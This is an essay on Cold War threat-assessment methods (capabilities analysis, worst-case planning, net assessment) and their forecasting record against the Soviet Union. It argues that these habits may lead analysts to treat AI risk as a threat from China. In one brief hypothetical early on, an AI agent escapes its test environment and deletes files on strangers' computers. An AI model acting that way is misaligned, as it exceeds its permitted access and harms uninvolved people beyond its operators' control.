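# How national security analysts assess threats, and how this shapes their view of artificial intelligence

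## Three habits of threat assessment

National security analysts estimate what other states could do to their country and advise governments on how to prepare. They work in intelligence agencies, defense ministries, military staffs and research institutes such as RAND, which studied nuclear strategy for the US Air Force during the Cold War. American officers and officials developed most of their methods between the end of World War I and the 1970s, long before modern artificial intelligence (AI), with Germany and later the Soviet Union in mind.

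Governments now ask the same profession to judge AI. Why might an analyst with this training think of China before the technology when they hear "AI risk"?

The phrase covers two dangers. A threat from a rival is harm that another state could do by having or using AI. For example, Chinese military hackers might use an AI system to find flaws in the software that runs American power stations. A risk from the technology is harm that could arise whichever country built the system, through accident, misuse or loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. An American company testing an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, might discover that the agent has left its test environment and is deleting files on strangers' computers. The files would still be lost if the company were in Shanghai, whereas the danger to the power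 stations would largely disappear if the hackers worked for a friendly government. One event can involve both dangers, as when a state steals a system and then loses control of it, but the remedies differ because keeping AI from a rival does not prevent an accident at home.

The simplest explanation for analysts' focus on China is that it is a large, well-armed rival and their job is to watch rivals. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, who studies how states judge an adversary's intentions, also cites a Brookings report that found mutual distrust over long-term intentions to be a central concern in US-China relations. The methods analysts use to assess threats may be another part of the explanation.

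### Judging what a rival can do

Capabilities-based assessment means judging a rival by what it could do with its forces and technology, rather than by what analysts think it intends. The practice comes from the battlefield, where an American commander's intelligence officer, the G-2, writes an "estimate of the enemy situation". The historian Abbot Smith described the procedure in January 1956 in *Studies in Intelligence*, the Central Intelligence Agency's new in-house journal. The G-2 first collects facts about terrain, weather, weapons, supplies, training and morale. From these he works out the enemy's capabilities, which are the courses of action open to it, such as attack, defense or withdrawal, and the forms each could take. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, defined enemy capabilities as the courses of action "of which the enemy is physically capable" and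 which would affect one's own mission, so a course of action can count even if the enemy has no wish to take it.

When Congress created the CIA in 1947, the agency had no doctrine of its own and borrowed this one. Smith adapted it by replacing the commander's mission with the security interests of the United States. He defined a capability as a course of action that a foreign nation or organization could take and that would affect those interests if carried out. He wrote that predicting what a nation will do is useful but depends partly on divination and luck, while setting out what a nation can do is a technique that an agency can teach its staff and refine.

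Harold Kehm's *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, a reply to Smith in the same issue, traces the preference for the second task to World War I. Until then, the Army had taught its intelligence officers to estimate the enemy's mission and deduce his moves from it. After the war, its teachers decided that this method relied too much on clairvoyance. One instructor used to cite a German general who had changed his mind four times in a single day and issued three different orders, so an intelligence officer who had read his intentions correctly that morning would have been wrong later in the day.

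Intentions are also easy to hide, and an enemy can fake them. Nations are no steadier than generals: few people, Smith pointed out, would have predicted that Tito, the Communist leader of Yugoslavia, would turn against Stalin, or that the United States would give up isolationism. Forces are a different matter. Kehm thought that an intelligence officer in the mid-1950s could readily estimate how many hydrogen bombs, intercontinental bombers and army divisions the Soviet Union could have by 1959, because such things need factories, crews and time. A planner whose own defenses take years to build has to start before the rival's intentions turn hostile, and the forces are the part of the picture that he can see coming. (All this is reasoning about bombers and divisions. It carries over less well to software, which a thief can copy in an afternoon.)

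In practice no one followed the rule strictly. Its most rigorous teachers held that a commander must treat every enemy capability as if the enemy were sure to use it. Smith doubted that any commander "worth his salt" had ever worked that way, and CIA estimators certainly did not, since any sizeable country can do far more things than a document can list. Britain could have conquered Iceland, for example, but American estimators left this out because it would have served no known British objective. Smith also thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to start a general war against the United States, yet no estimate on the Soviet Union would omit the possibility, because the consequences would have been so great.

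Leaving Iceland out is a judgment about intent. Colonel Sanford Kirtland had made the general point in a 1954 thesis at the Air War College, and the reviewer in the CIA journal argued more pointedly that since intelligence officers estimate intentions anyway, they should do so consciously. Otherwise an officer may believe he is using hard data on capabilities when his conclusion depends on a guess about what the enemy wants. Kehm disliked most of Kirtland's arguments but reached a similar conclusion. He wanted a separate paragraph on intentions in every estimate, with the evidence set out, and noted that Army doctrine for strategic intelligence had long called for both.

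Two years later the political scientist J. David Singer put capability and intent into one expression. Helen Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traced a saying that she had known as a defense analyst back to his 1958 article on disarmament, where it reads:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Both factors are estimates, so their product describes the threat an observer perceives, which may differ from the actual danger. Because the factors multiply, the perceived threat falls to zero if either of them does. Singer focused on capability and proposed that states hand their weapons to the United Nations. Greenhough observes that the Cold War threat ended instead because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell.

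A few invented figures, on a scale from 0 to 1, show how the expression behaves.

| Case | Estimated capability | Estimated intent | Perceived threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly state with a large arsenal | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival whose aims are uncertain | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| The same rival, hostile intent assumed | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| AI system that could do great damage by accident | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

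Once the analyst fixes intent at 1, threat equals capability. The rival in the table becomes four times as threatening without buying any weapons. From then on every new weapon counts in full, and a treaty, speech or troop withdrawal lowers the total only if it reduces what the rival is able to do. Even an analyst who is not a hawk can end up here by following the rule about hidden intentions, declining to estimate them and leaving the most cautious value in place. Something like this happened in Washington. According to Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the CIA's work on the subject, American officials regarded Soviet intentions as the fundamental element of the threat. Yet they more often assumed what those intentions were than argued for their view, while estimates of capabilities took up nearly all the collection and analysis.

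The bottom row of the table matters more for AI. Nobody intends an accident, so the intent factor is zero and so is the perceived threat, however much damage the system could do. A common formula for risk, probability multiplied by impact, leaves out intent and would give the faulty AI system a score well above zero. Greenhough compares this formula with Singer's expression and treats threat and risk as interchangeable, but they are interchangeable only where somebody means to cause the harm.

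### Planning for the worst

Worst-case assessment means planning against the most damaging plausible threat instead of the most likely one. Kehm distinguished it from a thorough application of the capabilities rule, with which it is easily confused. Under Army doctrine, the commander was to weigh his options against all of the enemy's capabilities and pick the one that would accomplish the mission most effectively. But Kehm had met a well-regarded officer who taught his staff to choose the option with the best chance against the enemy's "most dangerous capability". To Kehm this amounted to intentions-analysis, since the officer assumed that the enemy would do one particular thing. It could also be wasteful, because the course most certain to succeed might lose more lives than a slightly riskier one that would probably have worked.

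The habit survived such objections because underestimating a threat looks so much worse than overestimating it. Garthoff reports that no one directly asked whether American policy should address the most likely Soviet threat or the most dangerous one. Intelligence officers tended to decide for themselves, leaning toward the most plausible worst case. Underestimating the threat might lose the country a war, whereas they believed that overestimating it would only mean buying more protection than the country needed.

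Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 100 units from a threat with probability *p*. Without the precaution, the average loss is 100 × *p*. At a probability of 3%, that is 3 units, so the precaution is worth taking. At 0.5%, it is only half a unit, so the precaution is not worth taking. In general, a precaution is worth taking when *p* is greater than its cost divided by the loss it prevents, which in this example is 1%.

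So the threshold falls as the imagined loss grows. If the loss from the unmet threat would be 10,000 units instead of 100, the precaution is worth taking at any probability above 0.01%. No intelligence service can tell a one-in-ten-thousand chance of attack from a one-in-a-thousand chance, so estimating the probability no longer helps analysts decide whether to take the precaution. They argue instead about how bad the event would be and whether anyone can rule it out.

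The result depends on several assumptions. The precaution has to work. If it stops only half of the attacks, the threshold in the original example doubles to 2%. Cost and loss also have to be measurable in the same units, which is a strong assumption when the loss is a war. Finally, threats have to be considered together, because a staff that identifies forty dangers, each just above its threshold, will request forty precautions even if the budget covers only ten. Kehm saw an early form of this problem when he complained that the capabilities system encouraged officers to list remote possibilities.

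The most important assumption is that the precaution creates no new danger. This is true of insurance, which is why the word made overestimates sound harmless. A householder who buys too much fire insurance is somewhat poorer, but the house is no more likely to burn. Building arms, however, can create new danger. Suppose country A sees country B building bombers and, planning for the worst, builds bombers too. Analysts in country B, who learned the same methods, count A's bombers and disregard A's assurances, so B builds more. Neither government wanted a war, but each now faces a larger force than it did before anyone took precautions.

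Political scientists use the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. The idea dates from about 1950, and its best-known treatment is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978). The habits of assessment worsen this dilemma. Under Singer's expression, if analysts on both sides have fixed the other's intent at 1, each new weapon on one side raises the threat perceived by the other by the full amount of the added capability. Some precautions, such as bomb shelters, don't have this effect because they threaten nobody. But when a precaution creates a danger of its own, the 1% rule no longer holds, and the analyst has to compare two hazards.

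Garthoff thinks American estimators mostly treated Soviet intentions and forces as hard to observe but unaffected by the United States. With rare exceptions, they did not consider that Moscow might be reacting in part to American programs, or that their own assessments could alter the threat by shaping those programs. He attributes this oversight partly to a belief that Soviet aims were mainly offensive, which again puts a 1 in the intent column. The estimators may still have been right to worry, and their record on the Soviet Union was mixed.

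### Comparing two sides over decades

A list of what the enemy can do leaves out what one's own side can do about it. Smith called a capability "gross" if it ignored opposition and "net" if it allowed for it. The statement that Communist China could support about 150,000 troops in Indochina was gross, while the statement that Israel's army of 49,000 could defeat any of its immediate neighbors was net, and much more useful to a policymaker. Where American forces were involved, however, the military warned intelligence officers not to "G-2 our own policy", meaning that they should study the enemy and leave American plans alone. Smith complained that, as a result, no national estimate gave the probable outcome of a Soviet invasion of Western Europe against the forces that would meet it. Kehm disliked the words "gross" and "net", because a capability with no opposition is limitless and therefore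 uninformative, but he too wanted intelligence officers and planners to play out possible wars together. Officials were still arguing about this in the 1970s. The CIA's *What Role Should Intelligence Play in US-Soviet Net Assessments?* calls projections of Soviet forces "sterile" unless readers also learn what the trends would mean against the United States.

The answer that took hold was net assessment, a long-range comparison of two sides' strengths, weaknesses and trends, made to find lasting advantages. Its main developer was Andrew Marshall, an economist who joined RAND in 1949, moved to the National Security Council staff in 1972 and became the Pentagon's director of net assessment in October 1973. Thomas Skypek (2010), in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, quotes a 1966 paper in which Marshall set out the foundation of the method, that one can estimate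 a country's military power only relative to that of another country or alliance. Marshall's example was the German victory over France and Britain in 1940, which a count of troops and tanks would not have predicted.

He turned this into a program for the Cold War in an April 1972 study, *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets*. The United States was in a long arms race with the Soviet Union, he argued, and to compete well it should work out what kind of contest this was and clarify its own goals. His time scale was new. A G-2 asks what the enemy can do this week, and even national estimates seldom covered more than the next few years, but Marshall wanted to know which side would have the advantage over the coming decades, and in what areas.

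*Program for National Net Assessment*, a file under Henry Kissinger's name (1973), records the bureaucratic dispute through which the method entered government. In August 1972 Marshall's small group at the White House proposed comparing the efficiency and effectiveness of the American and Soviet military establishments. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, objected, in part because there was no well-understood method for doing so. Marshall doubted that a committee could define one, and in a March 1973 memorandum he called that option a "ploy" to get the departments involved before the real studies began. Later that month Kissinger, as national security adviser, ordered that a method be defined anyway.

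President Nixon accepted the committee's report in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 224*, which set up a standing committee for such studies. In September, the council's *National Security Study Memorandum 186* (1973) ordered the first one. It called for the costs to each country of producing and operating comparable forces, the trends in the competition, and the areas where the United States had a comparative advantage or disadvantage. This was essentially the study that Marshall's group had proposed thirteen months earlier, and the two sides to be compared were settled before anyone had agreed on what the comparison involved.

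The Defense Department has never published an official definition of net assessment, as a review from USAID, the American foreign aid agency, notes. Skypek's working definition is a comparative, diagnostic and forward-looking approach. Drawing on Marshall's memoranda of April and May 1973, among other sources, he identifies two features that distinguish it from other defense analysis. It examines the capabilities of one's own side (Blue) and the adversary (Red) together, and it stops at diagnosis, leaving the choice of policy to others. The USAID review quotes a description of net assessment as "what you do before strategy to get your strategy right". Analysts study long-term trends in spending and weapons, doctrine (how each side means to fight), asymmetries, and scenarios reaching twenty or twenty-five years ahead, which players often test in war games with a Red team and a Blue team.

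Asymmetries between rivals are central to this kind of assessment. Skypek invents a country called Green that buys combat aircraft for a decade but cannot afford precision munitions for them. Year by year the purchases look unremarkable. Then Green's economy grows, it buys the munitions, and its neighbor Orange, which has the stronger army and navy, falls badly behind in the air. An analyst who had followed the long trend would have seen the possibility. Balzer (2024) recounts a real case from Marshall's years at RAND. Marshall and his colleague Joseph Loftus found that the Soviet Union, scarred by the German invasion, was predisposed to spend heavily on defending its territory against air attack, and had made its air defense force a separate service. An American planner could use that finding, because new bombers might draw still more Soviet money into air defense and away from weapons that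 could reach the United States.

One strength of net assessment is that it can counter the worst-case habit. Analysts must describe both sides even-handedly, including the weaknesses of each, so an honest assessment should deflate an exaggerated threat as readily as it exposes a neglected one. But Skypek writes that net assessors also see relations between states as "inherently competitive rather than inherently cooperative". They look for advantages over the other side, so the method is not designed to find a danger that both sides share and neither could exploit.

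After the Soviet Union fell, practitioners looked for the next adversary ("Red"). Skypek thought the approach suited a world in which states such as China and India were gaining relative power. After Marshall died in March 2019, a retrospective in Foreign Affairs (2019) recommended his insights for an age of high-tech warfare and "rising revisionist powers such as China".

### A hazard without an opponent

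Each of these methods, as its practitioners developed it, starts from a named opponent. Smith's definition of capabilities-based assessment for the CIA covers what a foreign nation or organization could do. It excludes an AI accident at an American laboratory, both because no foreign actor caused it and because an intelligence agency would have to examine its own side. Net assessment cannot begin until someone has identified the opponent, called Red. Red can also be a terrorist or insurgent group, and Skypek mentions work on adapting the method to terrorism and the insurgency in Iraq.

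Worst-case assessment fits the pattern least well, because it doesn't require an enemy. The arithmetic in the 1% example works for a flood or a faulty reactor as well as for an army. But the people who used it had an enemy in mind, and their worst cases were things that Moscow might do.

The hypothesis is therefore that these methods may have no place for a hazard without an opponent, and that analysts trained in them will tend to see AI risk as a threat from China, even where the danger lies in the technology. It could be wrong, because rules for writing estimates do not determine what analysts can notice, and an analyst could keep all three habits and treat the AI system itself as the opponent. If many analysts do this, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. So would finding that their attention to China rises and falls with the evidence of what China is doing, because that evidence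 would then explain their concern without the habits.

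## How the habits performed against the Soviet Union

American analysts applied these habits to the Soviet Union for more than forty years, and historians can now check many of their forecasts. The forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, which gave the intelligence agencies' joint judgment and in which any agency could dissent. According to the CIA's *Intentions and Capabilities*, the agency had released several hundred estimates on the Soviet Union by 1993, mostly on nonstrategic matters, and another 80 on Soviet strategic forces became public in November 1994.

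Garthoff compares these estimates with the forces the Soviet Union actually built. Readers may want to discount his view that the CIA usually did better than the armed services, since he is a former CIA analyst writing for a CIA publication, but his counts of bombers and missiles are harder to dispute.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

From 1955 to 1957 American estimators projected that the Soviet Union would build 700 to 800 heavy bombers, the type that could reach the United States. The projection led to a public outcry over a "bomber gap" in Moscow's favor. But the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 that it used to refuel other aircraft in flight.

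The estimators knew little about what Soviet factories were producing, so they filled the gaps by asking what the Soviet air force would need. The US Air Force, whose projections the other agencies accepted, planned for intercontinental war and assumed the Soviets did too. By the same reasoning, estimators forecast in 1954 that the Soviet Union would have 850 tankers by 1959 to extend the range of its medium bombers, although its air force had never refueled planes in flight. It acquired about 70. It also built far more medium bombers than Washington expected, for use against targets in Europe and Asia. From 1954 to early 1957, estimators predicted that the medium bomber force would level off at about 700 aircraft by 1958, but by 1960 it had more than twice that many.

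The estimators forecast too many Soviet aircraft for a war against the United States and too few for a war closer to Moscow. A military "requirement" is a guess about what the other side wants to do with its forces, although it sounds like a fact about them, and the capabilities rule was supposed to keep such guesses out. By 1958 CIA analysts had lowered the projections with the help of photographs that U-2 spy planes took of Soviet aircraft plants.

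The missile gap followed at once. Until the spring of 1957, estimators expected the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961, which was nearly right. Then the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. The launches were good evidence that Soviet engineers could build a missile able to hit the United States, but not of how many Moscow would order. In December the agencies, in what Garthoff calls a "somewhat panicked reaction", forecast that the Soviet Union would have 100 ICBMs by mid-1959 and as many as 500 by mid-1961, but it had four in 1961.

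| Date of forecast | Forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–57 | 700–800 heavy bombers | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |
| 1954 | 850 tankers by 1959 | About 70 |
| December 1957 | Up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961 | 4 |
| August 1960 | Up to 700 ICBMs by mid-1963 | 209 |
| June 1961 | Up to 400 ICBMs by mid-1964 | 209 |
| June 1961 (Air Force dissent) | Up to 1,150 ICBMs by mid-1965 | 209 |

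The evidence was so thin that analysts drew opposite conclusions from the same fact. The Soviet Union stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959. Air Force intelligence took this to mean that the missile worked and was being deployed. Analysts in the CIA, Army and Navy suspected unsolved technical problems, and they were right. Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a handful of the bulky first model and wait for a better one. Satellite photographs settled the matter during 1961.

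The estimators' mistake was to go from "they can build this missile" to "they will build as many as they can". Nobody in Washington had solid information about Soviet production or plans. The estimators assumed a near-maximum effort because that seemed prudent, then mostly just calculated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce. In Singer's formula, they had set intent at 1. The Army and Navy had the same photographs and radar tracks as the Air Force and consistently forecast fewer missiles, so the habit of focusing on capabilities was not enough by itself to produce the high figures.

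In December 1960 the Air Force also made a prediction about Soviet behavior, warning of a "very critical" 24 months in which Moscow might use its advantage to make the United States choose between war and backing down. The Cuban missile crisis came within that time, but Moscow backed down, and Garthoff traces the crisis to Soviet weakness in long-range missiles.

The mistake may have done harm, contrary to the insurance argument. In 1961 the United States had about forty operational ICBMs and the Soviet Union had four. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, takes these figures from the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst. American experts who believed in the gap had pushed for a crash missile program, and the article argues that this program hastened the day when a president would have only minutes to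 decide how to answer a warning of attack. The United States would probably have built ICBMs anyway, but the belief in a gap gave it a reason to build them faster.

A smaller episode in 1960 shows that even a headcount can rest on assumptions. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, announced that he would cut his armed forces by a third from a current strength of 3,624,000. The latest American estimate was 4,325,000. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, ordered a fresh look, and when CIA analysts pressed the military services to justify their figures, the services often could not. Most Soviet divisions turned out to have far fewer men than American analysts had assumed. The new estimate called Khrushchev's figure "substantially correct", which meant that his public statement, which a careful analyst of capabilities would have discounted, had been more accurate than the American count.

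### The underestimates of the 1960s

After 1961 the missile forecasts erred in the other direction. Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND, wrote two articles about this in the journal *Foreign Policy*. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974), he began by asking what people who spoke of an arms race were counting, since budgets, launchers, warheads and explosive power can move in different directions. The article's charts and tables compared American forecasts with Soviet deployments.

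The forecasts came from the annual presentations that two defense secretaries made to Congress. In the sequel, Wohlstetter (1974) put the number at 51 predictions that included deployments the Soviet Union had not visibly started. Choosing such predictions was sensible, because a forecast made after a satellite has photographed a half-dug missile silo is nearly a count, whereas decisions about American weapons depended on what Moscow would do afterwards. Wohlstetter concluded that a theory of regular overestimation had developed in the same years that officials were underestimating the size of future Soviet forces.

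The declassified estimates, which he could not cite in 1974, bear him out. Garthoff gives the following figures for ICBM launchers.

| Date of estimate | Forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

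The number of Soviet launchers exceeded the top of the forecast range every time. In 1964 even the Air Force, usually the most pessimistic agency, foresaw only 600 to 900. The Soviet Union would probably have gone past 1,601 if the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreement had not frozen the number of launchers in 1972.

Garthoff attributes these low forecasts to the estimators again reasoning from a requirement. They thought that Moscow wanted a force large enough to deter an attack, concluded that a few hundred protected missiles would be enough, and wrote in 1964 that they did not expect Moscow to try to match the United States in numbers. Garthoff finds this hard to understand. The United States also said that it wanted only to deter, yet it was deploying more than 1,000 ICBMs. Estimators who had looked at their own side would have had a reason to expect the Soviet leaders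 to want a similar margin, or at least equal status.

The sequence of the two buildups also fits a security dilemma. From 1963 to 1967 the United States added 1,060 missiles and bombers to its strategic arsenal, and in the next five years the Soviet Union added 1,050. These figures do not show that one buildup caused the other, and Soviet leaders also had China to consider.

In reply to Wohlstetter's finding, a writer in The New York Review of Books argued that Soviet forces had rarely turned out larger than the estimated worst case, and that officials habitually treated the worst case as the probable one. This argument is wrong about the mid-1960s ICBM forecasts but fits the later record better. From 1978 to 1985, even the lowest estimate of future Soviet warheads was higher than the number the Soviet Union deployed.

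The most serious underestimate of the period was about Soviet intentions. In 1962 the agencies unanimously judged that Soviet leaders would probably not put long-range missiles in Cuba. John McCone, who had succeeded Dulles as the CIA's director, disagreed with his own estimators. U-2 flights proved him right when they found the missiles before the deployment was complete. His case shows that pessimists were sometimes right, even though they had been wrong about the missile gap.

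### Team B

By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in ICBM launchers, and the low forecasts of the previous decade made the official estimators look complacent. Several hard-line members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed giving a group of skeptics the same secret data to write a rival estimate. William Colby, then director of the CIA, refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

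The historian Richard Pipes led Team B, the group that studied Soviet aims. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that William Van Cleave, General John Vogt and Seymour Weiss joined him at the opening session on August 18. Two other teams wrote narrower technical reports on missile accuracy and air defense. According to the excerpts in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B*, the team's task was to see whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the official estimates suggested. Nobody commissioned a team to examine whether Soviet aims were less ambitious than estimated.

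Team B's method was nearly the reverse of capabilities-based assessment, because it inferred Soviet aims first and then treated Soviet weapons as confirmation of them. Team B complained that the official estimators relied too much on "hard" data, such as satellite photographs and test signals, and interpreted the data according to American ideas. It gave more weight to "soft" evidence about Soviet strategic thought, such as doctrine, political aims and past conduct. It concluded that Soviet leaders were mainly offensive in outlook, wanted superiority in every branch of the military and believed that they could fight and win a nuclear war. It deliberately did not assess their chances of success.

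Most of what it predicted did not happen:

- Team B expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire medium bombers by 1984. It had 235, and Team B had also considerably overstated their range.
- It foresaw a mobile system for shooting down ballistic missiles, and the Soviet Union never fielded one.
- It worried that Moscow would turn its mobile SS-20 missiles, which could reach Europe, into ICBMs. Moscow converted none.
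- It denied that the needs of the civilian economy were holding back Soviet strategic forces. Soviet leaders had in fact just slowed the growth of military spending, and they kept it slow for the next nine years.
- It allowed that within ten years the Soviet Union might expect enough superiority to challenge the West directly. Ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament.

Team B also suggested that a shorter-term threat might peak between 1980 and 1983. Earlier predictions of this kind had been unreliable. American worst-case estimates before 1952 usually put the moment of danger a year and a half to two years away, and it stayed that far away as the years passed.

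One of Team B's arguments shows how worst-case reasoning can become immune to evidence. American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without using sound, and Team B treated this absence as ominous. Secrecy does sometimes hide weapons programs. But if analysts raise their estimate of a threat whether or not they find evidence of a weapon, no intelligence report can lower it.

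Team B's defenders base their case on "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. In its introduction to excerpts from the report, the National Institute for Public Policy credits the report with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat and says some of the same faults persist in American assessments of adversaries today. At a conference on the CIA's record, Steven Rosen, a political scientist at Harvard, accepted that some of Team B's projections were wrong but argued that the exercise made analysts confront views they disliked. He said Soviet leaders thought that more weapons were better and that nuclear superiority was worth a great deal of money.

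They have a strong point about mirror-imaging, and the evidence for it is better than the evidence Team B offered. The missing tankers and the surplus medium bombers of the 1950s are both examples. Another is a February 1960 forecast that the Soviet Union would need 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, when it eventually built 709. American estimators called Europe and Asia "peripheral" theaters, but they were not peripheral to Moscow. Recognizing that a rival thinks differently, however, does not tell an analyst how it thinks. Team B stopped assuming that Soviet leaders wanted what Americans wanted and instead assumed that they wanted as much as they could get. Where Team B's claims can be tested, the second assumption did worse.

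Everyone had poor evidence on the central question of Soviet aims. The sponsor of a 1977 estimate of Soviet objectives admitted in its covering note, which the State Department has published, that there was "very little hard evidence" on Soviet aims for strategic forces. The estimate laid out two lines of argument and left readers to choose between them. Garthoff thinks that Team B changed the official estimates little beyond making some CIA statements on Soviet aims more cautious. Richard Betts, a Columbia political scientist who spoke at the same conference as Rosen, regretted that the two sides never fully debated the question. He thought the exercise should have been a contest between openly stated biases.

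### How reasonable forecasts added up to a bad one

Team B had also accused the estimators of looking at each Soviet weapon program in isolation and missing the cumulative effect. In 1982, CIA analysts found that adding up the programs was instead producing totals that were too high. The forecast for any one missile or bomber might be reasonable, but the combined forecasts exceeded what the Soviet Union ever bought, and buying that much would have required a huge and unlikely rise in spending. Every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast Soviet strategic forces would modernize.

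Suppose ten weapons programs each have a 70% chance of going ahead on schedule. An estimator who considers them one at a time will call each one likely and forecast ten new weapons, but on average only seven will arrive on schedule. If the programs are independent, the chance of all ten arriving on schedule is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. The chance is even lower when programs compete for the same money, because success for one makes delay more likely for another.

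The analysts could not say which programs would slip, so they had nothing specific to cut from the total. By 1986 they had a method that ran thousands of random simulations for each uncertain quantity and lowered the total to a more probable level. The CIA's director of Soviet analysis unsuccessfully proposed a footnote explaining the problem in that year's estimate, and the overestimates continued.

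Because no one had settled whether policy should address the most likely threat or the worst case, estimates mixed the two. After the Senate failed to ratify the SALT II treaty, signed in 1979, estimators gave equal standing to three forecasts: one in which Moscow kept to the treaty's limits, one in which it ignored them, and one in which it quickly broke out of them. Even in years when the first forecast was fairly accurate, readers also saw projections of a much larger buildup than the one that took place. Analysts could defend each forecast separately, but it was much harder to say how a defense secretary should use all three.

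The "window of vulnerability" was a less avoidable error, because analysts were following evidence that turned out to be misleading. The term referred to the fear that Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to destroy the Minuteman ICBMs, the main American land-based force, in their silos. Soviet test flights in late 1977 and early 1978 seemed to go better than expected, and by 1978 analysts thought the danger would arrive in 1980 or 1981. They lowered their accuracy figures in a 1983 reassessment, and the 1984–85 estimate moved the date to the early 1990s. Warhead forecasts were also too high. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), some projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. In 1990 it had about 10,700 strategic warheads in total, including those on submarines and bombers.

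Net assessment, the habit best suited to showing that a threat is overstated, might have corrected the picture, since the United States could still have retaliated with submarines and bombers if it had lost every Minuteman. The official estimators had noted this in 1973. Stansfield Turner, who then ran the CIA, went further in the 1979 estimate and included rough measures of what each side's forces could accomplish against the other's, which made Soviet forces look less formidable. All the military intelligence chiefs objected, and a year later they and Turner issued two separate sets of conclusions in one document. The chiefs held that comparisons from an American perspective belonged in the Defense Department. In the early 1980s the CIA agreed to leave such comparisons out of the national estimates, the government's most authoritative forecasts, and work with the Pentagon's net assessment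 office instead.

### How analysts and leaders judged intentions

Yarhi-Milo studied what people use to judge intentions, which are hard to know. She examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. Her three cases were the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union, the Reagan administration's view of it during his second term, and British views of Nazi Germany before World War II.

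She tested three explanations of how observers infer a rival's intentions. According to the capabilities thesis, they look at changes in the rival's armed forces. According to the behavior thesis, they look at other actions, such as invading a country, withdrawing from one or signing a binding treaty, that involve sacrifices or risks a state with different intentions would be unlikely to accept. Her own proposal, the selective attention thesis, is that different observers notice different signals. Leaders rely on their existing beliefs and on vivid experiences, especially meetings with the other side's leaders. Intelligence organizations rely on what they know best, usually the rival's military inventory.

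For each case she checked whether views of the rival's intentions changed when the supposed signal changed, and whether people cited that signal as their reason. She used only the passages in American estimates that dealt with intentions, to avoid mistaking a report about missiles for a judgment about aims.

Analysts and leaders differed markedly in how they assessed the Soviet Union. In February 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, sent the president a table that classified Soviet behavior as benign, neutral or malignant. The table left out Soviet forces, although their growth would have supported his argument. Carter changed his mind about Soviet aims after the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, partly because he felt that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, whom he had met that June, had deceived him. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still believed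 after the invasion that the Soviets were opportunists.

The intelligence agencies disagreed among themselves about Soviet aims too, but they based their arguments on the military balance. Agencies that thought Soviet forces were strong and confident expected an aggressive foreign policy, while those that thought them weaker expected a moderate one. The reasoning could be circular. Analysts used assumptions about intentions to forecast Soviet forces, then used the forecast as evidence of intentions.

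The British chiefs of staff reasoned similarly in the 1930s. They judged in late 1937 that German generals were unlikely to think their army strong enough for a land offensive before 1939–40, and in April 1938 that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. As Yarhi-Milo acknowledges, this case supports the thesis less strongly, because in Britain the Foreign Office had the job of judging political intentions. She also did not ask whether anyone's reading of intentions was correct, and by studying agreed reports she may have missed individual analysts who reasoned differently.

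Analysts who infer a country's aims from its military forces are likely to be slow to notice when the aims change first. On December 1, 1988, American estimators wrote that they had seen no clear sign of new Soviet security concepts taking hold under Gorbachev. Less than a week later, he told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. In June, CIA analysts working partly from published debates among Soviet officials had suggested that he might well make unilateral cuts. The joint estimates, which required every agency's agreement, did not reflect that view.

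Yarhi-Milo's findings also limit how much of policy these habits can explain. In her two Cold War cases, she found no sign that leaders used the national estimates to judge Soviet intentions. Turner recalled deferring to Carter on what Brezhnev would do next because Carter had met Brezhnev and he had not. A president may see a rival as a threat because of an invasion, a broken promise or a bad meeting, regardless of what his analysts have counted.

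### What carries over to AI

Analysts' errors about the Soviet Union were mostly about things they could not observe. From the early 1960s their counts of existing forces were generally accurate, but their forecasts of future forces were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Betts thought the most useful thing an estimate could do was separate what analysts observe from what they deduce and what they assume. An analyst of AI can do the same by separating what a rival's system does in tests today from what the rival may have in two years, and by writing down the assumption about the rival's aims that connects the two.

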